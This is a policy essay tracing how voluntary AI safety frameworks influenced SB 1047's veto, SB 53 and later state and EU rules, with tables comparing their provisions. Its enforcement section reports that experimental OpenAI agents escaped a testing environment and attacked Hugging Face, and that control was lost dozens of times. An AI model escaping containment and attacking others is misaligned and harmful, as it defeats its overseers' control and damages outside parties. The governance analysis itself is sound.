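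From 2026, each developer would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. A senior executive would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance, and the company would have had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. Other provisions would have protected whistleblowers and required data centre operators to check the identity of customers buying enough computing power to train a covered model.

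The attorney general could seek the largest fines only if a violation caused death, injury, damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. For a first violation, the maximum was 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30 percent for later violations. For a model that took $200 million of computing power to train, the maximums would be $20 million and $60 million. Auditors and data centre operators that broke the rules, and companies that retaliated against whistleblowers, faced smaller fines whether or not any harm occurred. The attorney general could also sue for damages, or ask a court to order a company to comply before any harm had occurred.

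The core of the bill was close to what some developers already did. In a July 2024 letter, Anthropic (2024) called the bill's protocols "broadly similar in spirit" to its own policy and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the start-up Magic. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, thezvi, a blogger who supported the bill, summarised most of it as requiring developers to have a policy, publish it and follow it. Developers would still have chosen their own tests and tripwires.

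The companies' voluntary frameworks had no equivalent of the bill's compulsory audits, its fines or the powers it would have given the attorney general. The bill would also have let courts judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care partly by asking whether its protocol was worse than those of companies with comparably powerful models. If every company had a weak framework, a weak protocol would have passed this comparison, although the court could also have weighed other evidence.

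### Amendments and votes

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. Under an early version, developers would have judged, before training a model, whether they could rule out a "hazardous capability", and certified their answer under penalty of perjury to a new state body, the Frontier Model Division. In March the California Chamber of Commerce (2024), writing for a coalition of trade groups, objected that a developer cannot test a model before training it.

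The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May, the same week as the Seoul commitments. In June the Assembly's privacy committee accepted the Chamber's point about testing but tightened the bill in other ways. The amended bill required every developer of a covered model to have a protocol, made audits compulsory, and more clearly banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

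Legislators made larger concessions in August. They abolished the planned Frontier Model Division, removed the criminal penalties for perjury and narrowed the state's power to act before harm occurred. They also replaced a duty to provide "reasonable assurance" against critical harm with a duty to take "reasonable care". Kohler (2024), in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, notes that some advocates considered the result a watered-down compromise. Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, point out that AI developers already owed the public reasonable care under general negligence law, so the bill would mostly have clarified an existing duty.

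The Assembly passed the amended bill on 28 August. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports the vote as 41 to 9, while *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), from the legislative tracker FastDemocracy, lists 48 votes in favour. The counts probably differ because members may add their votes after the roll call. The Senate approved the final version the next day.

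Companies' promises had evidently not persuaded most legislators that a law was unnecessary. But the bill's 48 votes in the Assembly were six short of the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto, so its fate depended on Newsom.

### Anthropic's argument that frameworks were too new

Anthropic's July letter is the clearest case of a developer citing safety frameworks as a reason to weaken the bill. The company declined to support the bill as it stood but promised to do so if legislators accepted all of its amendments. It objected mainly to "pre-harm enforcement", which would let the state penalise a company for an inadequate protocol even if no catastrophe had happened.

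Anthropic based this objection largely on how new safety frameworks were. Its own policy was the first in the industry and "less than a year old". Its leaders had spent months drafting the policy, yet they found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. The company concluded that the field needed "iteration and experimentation, not prescriptive enforcement". It also argued that state officials had never built a frontier model and might require precautions that did not work.

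Under Anthropic's alternative, the state would require every developer of a covered model to publish a protocol but would not decide what was in it. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only if a company failed to publish or follow its protocol, made false statements about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. If a catastrophe happened, a company whose poor protocol had contributed to it would be more likely to be liable.

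Anthropic cited the same experience in support of the bill's central requirement. It had applied its policy to two major product launches and found it effective and not too burdensome, so it supported requiring all frontier developers to have a similar one. As the stepping-stone argument predicts, a company had tried a practice and then recommended it to legislators. But the same letter also asked legislators to let companies decide what their policies contained, as the substitution argument predicts.

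| What Anthropic requested | What the final bill did |
|---|---|
| End most enforcement before harm | Limited the largest fines to harm or imminent threats, but still allowed earlier court orders |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished it, but moved some of its powers to another agency |
| Consider the quality of a company's protocol when judging reasonable care | Included this |
| Remove references to perjury | Removed the criminal penalties |
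| Remove rules on uniform pricing | Removed them |
| Remove identity checks on data centre customers | Kept them |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | Kept the 72-hour limit |
| Narrow the protections for whistleblowers | Kept them broad |

On 21 August Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and its own proposal. It believed the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", but was not certain. It also explained that voluntary frameworks were not enough, because some companies still had none and nothing prevented a company from misleading the public about its protocol or its test results. Anthropic doubted that Congress would act in time. It would have had little reason to volunteer these points to the governor if it had wanted its own framework to forestall the bill.

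It is uncertain how many of the August amendments Anthropic caused. Several closely match its requests, but trade groups had been objecting to the bill's perjury provisions and the Frontier Model Division since March. Wiener had also told an audience in July that he was open to dropping the division, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024).

If no company had had a framework, opponents could still have argued that it was too early for strict rules, and their case would have been stronger because there would have been even less agreement about good practice. Meta, which had not yet published a framework, complained in June that the bill was "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat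 on the US House science committee, objected to "premature requirements" based on an underdeveloped science. Anthropic's version of the argument was probably more credible because the company had a framework and could describe the difficulties from experience.

### What other opponents wrote about voluntary commitments

Trade groups and OpenAI also cited voluntary commitments when they opposed the bill. But they mainly meant the promises companies had made to the White House in July 2023, before the first safety framework. Those promises covered matters such as testing and security, and had no tripwires.

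The most direct example is the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), which urged Assembly members on 23 August to vote no. The Chamber called for a national approach to avoid a patchwork of rules, "which is why many of our members have signed on" to the White House commitments. It also cited draft guidance from the federal AI Safety Institute as evidence that Washington was acting. The Chamber therefore used the commitments as one part of its case for leaving AI regulation to the federal government.

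On 6 September the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Newsom to veto the bill. It again cited the commitments, along with executive orders by Newsom and President Biden, to show that its members supported safe AI. It offered to support "something similar" in California, through either an executive order or a bill the following year.

In March, the Chamber had used the commitments differently, as a benchmark for how much a law should demand. It complained that the bill was "more far-reaching than anything seen to date in voluntary commitments". This comes close to the substitution argument's prediction that laws will stop at existing practice. However, the same sentence also compared the bill with federal guidance and foreign laws, and the Chamber was criticizing a much stricter version than the one Newsom received.

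OpenAI (2024) told Wiener on 21 August that the federal government should regulate frontier models, because weapons risks are a matter of national security and differing state laws would slow innovation. It listed the White House commitments among existing federal efforts and wrote that they had "provided a valuable framework to standardize and formalize safety efforts". It did not claim that the commitments made a law unnecessary or mention its own Preparedness Framework. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised any provision of the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024).

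OpenAI's preference for federal rules was less reassuring because Congress was not about to pass any. In its letter, OpenAI named three federal bills it had endorsed, which it described as giving congressional backing to the AI Safety Institute, widening access to research computing and supporting AI education. None of these aims involves requiring developers to test a model or publish a framework.

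Biden's executive order required some developers to share test results with the government, but the Republican Party had promised to repeal it. Counting the voluntary commitments as part of federal action made that action look more substantial than it was. The commitments therefore indirectly supported the case against the bill, although opponents argued that Washington was handling the danger, not that companies were.

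Google claimed that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, and Meta claimed that it would deter innovation. The passages The Markup quotes from their letters do not mention voluntary commitments, but they are too short to show what else the companies argued. NetChoice (2024), a technology trade group, called the harms "entirely theoretical". An opponent who believes this has little reason to add that companies are already guarding against those harms.

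These letters also did not draw on Karnofsky's remark that it was probably too early to require specific commitments, because his primer appeared only 16 days before the veto.

### How supporters used the same promises

Supporters relied on voluntary commitments in their arguments more than opponents did. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection told legislators that the requirements were "not onerous", partly because the risk assessments broadly matched "procedures these developers already claim to implement". A coalition that included the Future Society, a nonprofit, described the bill as building on the White House commitments. Wiener called it a "commonsense measure" to codify what large companies had already promised, according to ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*.

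The day after the veto, the head of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, also argued that the bill "simply aimed to hold" the largest companies to their voluntary commitments on basic safety testing (Aguirre, 2024, *Statement on the veto of California bill SB 1047*). Kohler and Klaus report that supporters also cited the Seoul commitments.

This was awkward for developers, because a company that has promised to test its models has to explain why the law should not require it to. But "simply" was an exaggeration, since companies had not promised to accept annual outside audits, court orders or fines. The Chamber's March complaint would be an exaggeration in the other direction if applied to the final bill, because legislators had by then removed many of the provisions that went furthest beyond existing practice.

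Supporters also argued that promises were unreliable. Wiener told legislative hearings that "we don't know who will run these companies in a year or five years", or what pressure they would be under to make a profit. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, said he had witnessed a breach of safety procedures in 2022, when Microsoft released an early OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India without approval. He did not trust the company to follow its own procedures when a lot of money was at stake.

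None of this won over most of the companies that had made the promises. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft all opposed the bill. Aguirre concluded that they wanted to be "accountable to no one", but a company could intend to keep its promises and still object to the new liability. Still, the companies' opposition counts against the stepping-stone argument's prediction that developers will accept laws requiring what they already do.

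### What Newsom gave as his reasons

Newsom (2024) did not mention voluntary commitments or safety frameworks in his veto message. He objected first that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, and so could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone was using the model in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

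Parts of Newsom's message contradict the idea that companies' promises had reassured him. He wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted" and that consequences for bad actors must be "clear and enforceable". He disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. He thus rejected the claim that only the federal government should regulate, which OpenAI and the Chamber had supported by citing the White House commitments.

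Newsom's veto message may draw on Anthropic's argument about novelty. In an August letter, the company had told him that strategies for reducing the risk were "in a state of rapid evolution", and had recommended "very adaptable regulation". Newsom wrote that such strategies were "rapidly evolving" and that "adaptability is critical". People often describe AI policy in such terms, so the similarity may be a coincidence. If he or his staff did draw on the letter, they reached a different conclusion from Anthropic, which thought the amended bill was probably worth having.

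Newsom's objection about model size is closer to the Chamber's argument, in its request for a veto, that "equating model size to risk" made the bill both too broad and too narrow. But his doubts seem to have predated the veto campaign. At a symposium in May, he warned of the danger if California were to "over regulate" and "chase a shiny object", and the Chamber quoted a version of this remark back to him in September.

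A governor may leave his real reasons out of a veto message, because it is a public justification. *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a statement from Senator Scott Wiener's office, quotes his complaint that Newsom criticised the bill for going both too far and not far enough, and had not raised these points while there was still time for changes. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, blamed the technology industry's influence. If she was right, companies may have mentioned their commitments to Newsom in private, but nothing in either statement suggests that they did.

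### Other explanations for the defeat

Developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download and modify, feared that the bill would make them liable for what strangers did with their models. This probably explains much of Meta's opposition. The bill's effect on open models also worried academics who had no safety framework to defend. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li thought it would "shackle open-source development". But legislators had already limited the shutdown requirement to copies that a developer controls, and Newsom did not mention open models in his veto message. Concern about open models therefore explains the strength of the opposition better than it explains the veto.

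Liability worried other developers too. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, another sponsor, told The Markup that "liability is alien to tech" and that this was what companies were afraid of. Bailey (2024) defended the veto in *Why the Veto of California Senate Bill 1047*, likening the bill to penalising carmakers for accidents. He wanted more research and greater transparency before any such law. He did not mention voluntary commitments, which would have been an obvious point to add if he had thought they made the bill unnecessary.

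Economic competitiveness is a better supported explanation for Newsom's veto. He opened his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he warned against curtailing innovation. He had raised the same concern in May. The Chamber, Google and OpenAI told state officials that the bill would damage California's position, and OpenAI added that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state.

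It is harder to know how much weight to give Newsom's objection to regulating models by size. Taken literally, it calls for a law that covers more models than SB 1047 did. But SB 53, the successor he signed in 2025, also uses a threshold of computing power, which suggests he could accept one when he was satisfied with the rest of a bill.

Together, these explanations almost fully explain the veto without the voluntary commitments. The commitments could still have had a small effect, for instance by making companies seem responsible enough for Newsom to risk waiting another year.

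### The missing document

The best evidence that voluntary commitments contributed to the veto would be a memo in which Governor Newsom's staff recommended it because developers had already promised to take the precautions in the bill. Notes of a meeting where a company made that argument and Newsom accepted it would be almost as good. A developer's internal plan to publish a framework in order to stop the bill would prove that it meant to forestall regulation, but not that the plan worked. For the August amendments, the equivalent would be a drafting record showing that legislators limited fines because Anthropic had told them frameworks were too new.

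No document of this kind is publicly known. Its absence is only weak evidence against the claim that voluntary commitments helped defeat SB 1047, because such documents rarely become public and much lobbying happens in conversation. But the case for that claim currently depends on a few sentences in lobbying letters, most of which are about the White House promises rather than if-then commitments.

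## The laws of 2025 and 2026 that require safety frameworks

On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill by the same senator. New York and Illinois have since passed laws on the same pattern, and a European Union code of practice asks developers for similar safety documents. These texts are better evidence than the veto because readers can compare them with the companies' frameworks and, in places, work out what legislators copied.

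### What SB 53 requires

California's *SB 53* (2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, the same threshold as in SB 1047. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Large developers must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework".

The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, its mitigations, the security of unreleased model weights, its use of outside assessors and its internal governance. A catastrophic risk is a risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass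 destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

SB 53 does not set the companies' thresholds or specify how well a mitigation has to work, so a company can comply by following a framework that commits it to very little. It can also rewrite the framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

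Before or when it releases a new model, a large developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and disclose how much outsiders took part in those assessments. About every three months, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. It must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether it is following its framework.

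A company that breaks its own safety framework violates the act, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. This turned a voluntary promise into a legal duty from 1 January 2026, when the act took effect (Goodwin, 2025).

### New York, Illinois and the bills behind them

New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before SB 53 became law. The bill was much stricter then. An early text from the New York State Senate called for tests of whether a model posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", senior staff responsible for compliance, and enough detail for third-party checks. These provisions closely resemble those of SB 1047. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary texts by the Washington think tank CSIS, an earlier version would also have barred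 developers from deploying high-risk models.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, but only after legislators agreed to change it. In her memorandum, she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments replaced much of the text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. The state Senate approved them 58 to 1, according to AI Law Wiki, and Hochul signed them on 27 March 2026. They take effect on 1 January 2027.

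The final act, New York's *S. 8828*, is still somewhat tougher than SB 53. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and repeat violations can cost $3 million each. To develop or operate a frontier model in the state, a large developer must file a statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and pay a share of the office's costs. This is closer to registration than to licensing, since the statement mostly identifies the company's owners and contacts. The department also has broad power to make rules, so New York's requirements could become stricter without another vote. But the act has no whistleblower protections, which legislators removed from an earlier version.

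Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It follows the same template but adds an annual audit by an independent third party, which neither of the other states requires. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audits begin a year later, according to Latham & Watkins. The auditor checks whether the company complies with the act, including whether it follows its own framework. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, told Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, that if a company does everything its framework promises, an auditor will confirm it, "and yet it's still a risky thing to have out in the world".

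Bills in Michigan and Massachusetts had not passed when CSIS finished its comparison in June 2026. Michigan's would require audits, while the Massachusetts bill is similar to SB 53. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier*, a report from late October 2026, covers the enacted laws of California, New York and Illinois, and neither bill is among them. Virginia and Connecticut have enacted a different model, based on independent verification organisations.

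### The European code and the duty behind it

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills in details that the act leaves open. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories commit to writing a framework and following it. Companies that do not sign must still comply with the act.

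The EU route covers more models and risks than the American laws. Its strictest duties apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold, and the EU's AI Office can designate smaller models. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that only three models exceeded California's threshold and about fifteen more fell between the two. The real numbers are probably higher, because developers rarely publish how much computation they use for training. The EU code also covers risks to fundamental rights and large-scale manipulation, which the state laws leave out.

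The code requires outside evaluation unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the company cannot find qualified evaluators. Signatories also agree to go ahead with a model only if they have judged its risks acceptable, which is the part of an if-then commitment that the state laws lack. They write the criteria themselves, but the AI Office can question them.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
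|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from January 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Main threshold | 10²⁶ calculations and $500 million revenue | Same as California | Same as California | 10²⁵ calculations, or designation |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
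| Outside assessment | Developer describes its approach | Developer describes its approach | Annual audit | Required, with exceptions |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Illinois reporting deadline is the one Dougherty gives; CSIS, working from the bill as it stood in June, gives 15 days.

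### Tracing the provisions to their sources

All these measures share four elements with the Seoul commitments: a written framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. The resemblance doesn't prove borrowing, since people worried about the same dangers might arrive at the same list, but there is direct evidence of borrowing in California. In SB 53, the legislature found that the major developers had already made publishing frameworks an "industry best practice", but that not every developer's reporting was "consistent and sufficient". It concluded that mandatory reporting was necessary.

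California's legislature knew about the voluntary frameworks, built on them, and gave their unevenness as a reason to legislate. This is close to what the stepping-stone hypothesis predicts, and the opposite of what we would expect if the promises had reassured legislators. New York's act contains the same finding with a few words changed, which shows that New York copied California. The finding should therefore not count as a second legislature's independent judgement.

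SB 53's framework requirement came partly from a group of experts. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom commissioned their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which appeared in June 2025 and recommended greater transparency, outside evaluation of models and whistleblower protections. On 9 July, Senator Scott Wiener announced amendments that turned SB 53 into a transparency law for the largest companies. The amendments drew on the report's "trust, but verify" approach, according to Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, explains the reasoning: companies hold much of the technical expertise, so they should design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies check their claims.

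Anthropic published its own proposal for a transparency law in the same month. Unlike its Responsible Scaling Policy, the proposal was a recommendation to legislators, and CSIS notes that it appeared while they were discussing the main state bills. Its influence would be hard to separate from that of the expert report or the existing frameworks, because all three recommended much the same thing.

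SB 53's ten subjects include several that companies had promised to address in Seoul, such as thresholds, mitigations, internal governance and outside involvement. But the Seoul signatories also promised "not to develop or deploy" a model whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds, and none of the three state laws requires this. A state can enforce that promise only while it is in the company's own framework, and the company can take it out. Anthropic removed its commitment to pause from its framework weeks after SB 53 took effect.

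Other provisions have different origins. The threshold of 10²⁶ calculations comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The 72-hour deadline is common in rules on data breaches and cyberattacks. The Seoul text has no whistleblower protections. Companies' frameworks therefore supplied the central document that these laws require, but not most of the means of checking whether a company is telling the truth.

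Influence is harder to trace in Europe. EU institutions were already negotiating the AI Act's duties for these models when the first frameworks appeared in the autumn of 2023, so the frameworks probably had little influence on those duties. The code came later, and its drafters had several frameworks to work from. CSIS cites a comparison by Oxford researchers that found "a great deal of alignment" between the frameworks and the code. It attributes this to "coevolution", in which the same companies, academics and campaign groups took part everywhere. Bengio supported SB 1047 and then chaired the code's working group on technical risk mitigation. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford co-wrote the California report and was vice-chair of the code's group on transparency. With so much overlap, it may be impossible to say clearly which text influenced which.

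### What remained of SB 1047

| Final version of SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Write, publish and follow a safety protocol | Kept |
| Cover models above 10²⁶ calculations that cost over $100 million | Kept the first figure; replaced the second with a revenue test for most duties |
| Do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Dropped |
| Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Dropped as a duty; the findings mention "due care" |
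| Plan for a full shutdown | Dropped |
| Hire an independent auditor every year | Dropped |
| Report incidents within 72 hours | Softened to 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent |
| Pay up to 10 percent of a model's computing cost for a first violation, 30 percent after that | Softened to $1 million per violation, but with no need to show harm |
| Face court orders before any harm occurs | Dropped, except to protect whistleblowers |
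| Protect whistleblowers, including contractors | Softened; the new protections cover only employees who work on risk |
| Check the identity of data centre customers | Dropped |

SB 53 kept the clauses of SB 1047 that matched what leading companies already did and dropped or softened nearly all the others. For a model that took $200 million of computing power to train, the largest fine for a first violation fell from $20 million under SB 1047 to $1 million under SB 53. But SB 53 lets California fine a company for breaking its own framework even without harm or an imminent threat, which SB 1047 required for its largest fines. SB 53 also covers the risk of a model escaping human control, which CSIS identifies as new to the state bills.

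SB 53 closely resembles Anthropic's proposal of July 2024, under which the state would require a safety protocol but let the company decide its contents. Anthropic had also asked for a 15-day deadline for reporting safety incidents, narrower whistleblower protections and no identity checks on data centre customers. SB 53 met all three requests, none of which SB 1047 had met.

In its proposal a year before SB 53, Anthropic had suggested that a poor protocol should make a developer more likely to be liable after a catastrophe. SB 53 contains no such rule. On at least this point, the law required less than a leading developer had been willing to accept, so existing practice was not the only thing that limited its requirements.

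### Who supported these laws and who fought them

The California Legislature's analysis lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as the sponsors of SB 53. The first two had also sponsored SB 1047. Anthropic endorsed the bill shortly before the final votes, while OpenAI opposed it, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). The Senate passed the final version 29 to 8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*).

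Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that industry lobbying weakened California's bill before it passed. In July 2025, legislators added a requirement to hire outside evaluators, but they removed it before the final vote. Late amendments also narrowed the whistleblower clauses, which weakened safeguards that critics had wanted, according to Winshell's later *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025). New York's original bill also included outside evaluation, but the provision met fierce opposition and was dropped.

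In Europe, the companies objected that compulsory outside evaluation went beyond the AI Act. Bengio replied that they should not "grade their own homework". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code of practice anyway. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

By the spring of 2026, the largest developers had become more supportive of state laws. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill even though it required audits. Only five senators voted against it. OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told a Senate committee that Illinois, California and New York could "help create a de facto national direction of travel" by aligning their laws. The trade group TechNet still objected to the audits because there were no national standards for auditors to apply.

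Developers accepted duties that they already carried out, as the stepping-stone hypothesis predicts. But OpenAI's move from opposing the first such law to supporting the third may not mean that it changed its mind about regulation. Once California had a law, a similar one in Illinois added little to the company's costs, and matching laws were better for it than conflicting ones.

### Whether the commitments helped the laws pass or limited them

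On the more favourable account, the frameworks gave legislators a requirement that companies could meet. A dozen companies had already written safety plans, so it was hard to argue that publishing one was impossible, and much of the opposition to SB 1047 had focused on provisions that went beyond such plans. CSIS finds that the "heaviest regulatory approaches have failed to gain traction", while bills that mirrored industry practice became law. If the veto of SB 1047, a stricter bill, is any guide, the realistic alternative to SB 53 in 2025 may have been no law.

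Critics can read the same record as evidence that voluntary commitments have limited binding regulation. Under each state's law, the company sets its own thresholds, chooses its own mitigations and decides what counts as sufficient. Making the promises enforceable also gives companies a reason to promise less and in vaguer terms, because specific commitments expose them to fines. Laws that start from current practice may be hard to strengthen once companies have organised their compliance around them.

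New York provides the best evidence for this second account. Its legislature passed a stricter bill, but the governor then replaced much of it with text from California's SB 53. CSIS suggests that SB 53 produced a "lock-in effect", in which other states moved quickly towards the mildest version that had succeeded. If so, the companies' frameworks weakened New York's law indirectly, by shaping SB 53, and developers did not need to argue in Albany that their promises made a law unnecessary.

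Still, it is unclear whether the frameworks kept the laws from being stricter. Both legislatures passed stricter bills while the frameworks existed, and in both states the governor was the obstacle. Newsom's veto message and the published objection from Hochul's memorandum do not mention companies' promises. Lobbying, fear of losing AI companies to other states and a wish for uniform rules could each have produced the same laws.

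Europe also had access to the frameworks, and its code goes further than any of the state laws, so something else must explain the difference between the European code and California's law. The most obvious cause is that the AI Act already required developers to reduce risks before the code was written, and the frameworks helped fill in the details of that duty. The American states had no such general duty, so the frameworks became most of the law there.

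The strictest state laws have also become slightly stricter. Illinois made audits compulsory less than a year after California had dropped them, and New York added registration and a regulator with power to make rules. These additions go beyond existing practice.

### Karnofsky's timeline and the actual dates

Karnofsky's primer of September 2024 put regulation based on mature practices about two years away, but the laws arrived sooner. The EU had already adopted the AI Act, and it published the code ten months after the primer. Newsom signed SB 53 just over a year after the primer, and Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act after fifteen months. Only the Illinois law, which Pritzker signed after twenty-two months, came close to Karnofsky's estimate.

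The order also differed from the one Karnofsky expected, in which standards and audits come before regulation. Illinois passed its law first, and the audits it requires will start in 2028. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards, although few standards specific to these risks existed when it passed. TechNet objected to the Illinois audits, in effect, because it thought legislators had skipped a stage.

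He described regulation that would draw on tested practices and eventually be stricter than companies wanted. The state laws mostly require companies to have practices, without setting a standard for their quality, so the early dates do not show that his method worked faster than he expected. The laws are consistent with his advice not to prescribe specific commitments too early, and SB 53's reports may supply some of the experience he thought regulators needed. By his timetable, the more demanding stage would be due about now, but none of the three states has yet enacted a law specifying when a developer must stop.

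### Enforcement so far

No penalty under SB 53 is publicly known, and the New York and Illinois laws are not yet in force. The European Commission could not fine these developers until August 2026, so a lack of EU cases would not mean much.

Fortune (2026) reported the first public accusation under SB 53 within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework, and therefore the law, by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had classified the model as its first with a "high" cybersecurity risk. Before 2026, such a complaint could only have damaged the company's reputation. SB 53 lets the attorney general, but no one else, seek a penalty of up to $1 million for such a violation.

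A more serious test came in July, when experimental OpenAI models escaped from a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 AI agents took part over two and a half days. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that state officials concluded the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The law counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and most of its other categories also require injury or catastrophic harm. SB 1047's definition did not require anyone to be hurt, so it might well have covered the attack. Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have signed the earlier bill.

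In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, the law it had opposed. Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that the company wanted the law to "be amended to expand safeguards". The request fits the common-cause hypothesis better than the stepping-stone hypothesis, because a public failure, rather than a successful trial of voluntary practices, seems to have prompted it.

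On 16 November Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, "failed to comply with its own internal policies", and lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI had said in August that it was building more isolated testing environments and adding monitoring.

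The statutes cited at the head of the complaint are California's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. They allow penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, far below SB 53's maximum, but the state can use them to seek court orders that would change how OpenAI tests its models. SB 53 provides only fines for a breach of a framework.

If the state wins, developers will learn that a misleading public promise about safety can be unlawful even without an AI-specific law. Voluntary commitments would then have had some legal force from the start, at least in California. The case also reveals a gap in the new law. After a frontier developer lost control of its models and they attacked another company, the state's first major lawsuit relied on statutes unrelated to safety frameworks.

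## How developers kept, broke and rewrote their commitments

California's lawsuit accuses one company of breaking its own policies. Researchers have also tried to measure how well the industry keeps its promises, which matters for the charge of safety-washing. They mostly had to rely on what companies publish, so they learned more about the promises than about the companies' conduct.

### How outsiders scored the companies

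Companies' records on the 2023 White House commitments are relatively easy to compare because every company agreed to the same list. The signatories said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. The researchers answered them for each of the 16 companies, using only what the companies had disclosed by the end of 2024.

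Apple scored lowest, at 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, scored highest, each with at least 60 percent. The average of about 50 percent understates how well frontier developers did, because some signatories mostly do not build models and had little reason to publish rules for protecting model weights. But Meta, which does build models, also scored zero on that commitment. The White House had not set up any way to monitor the promises.

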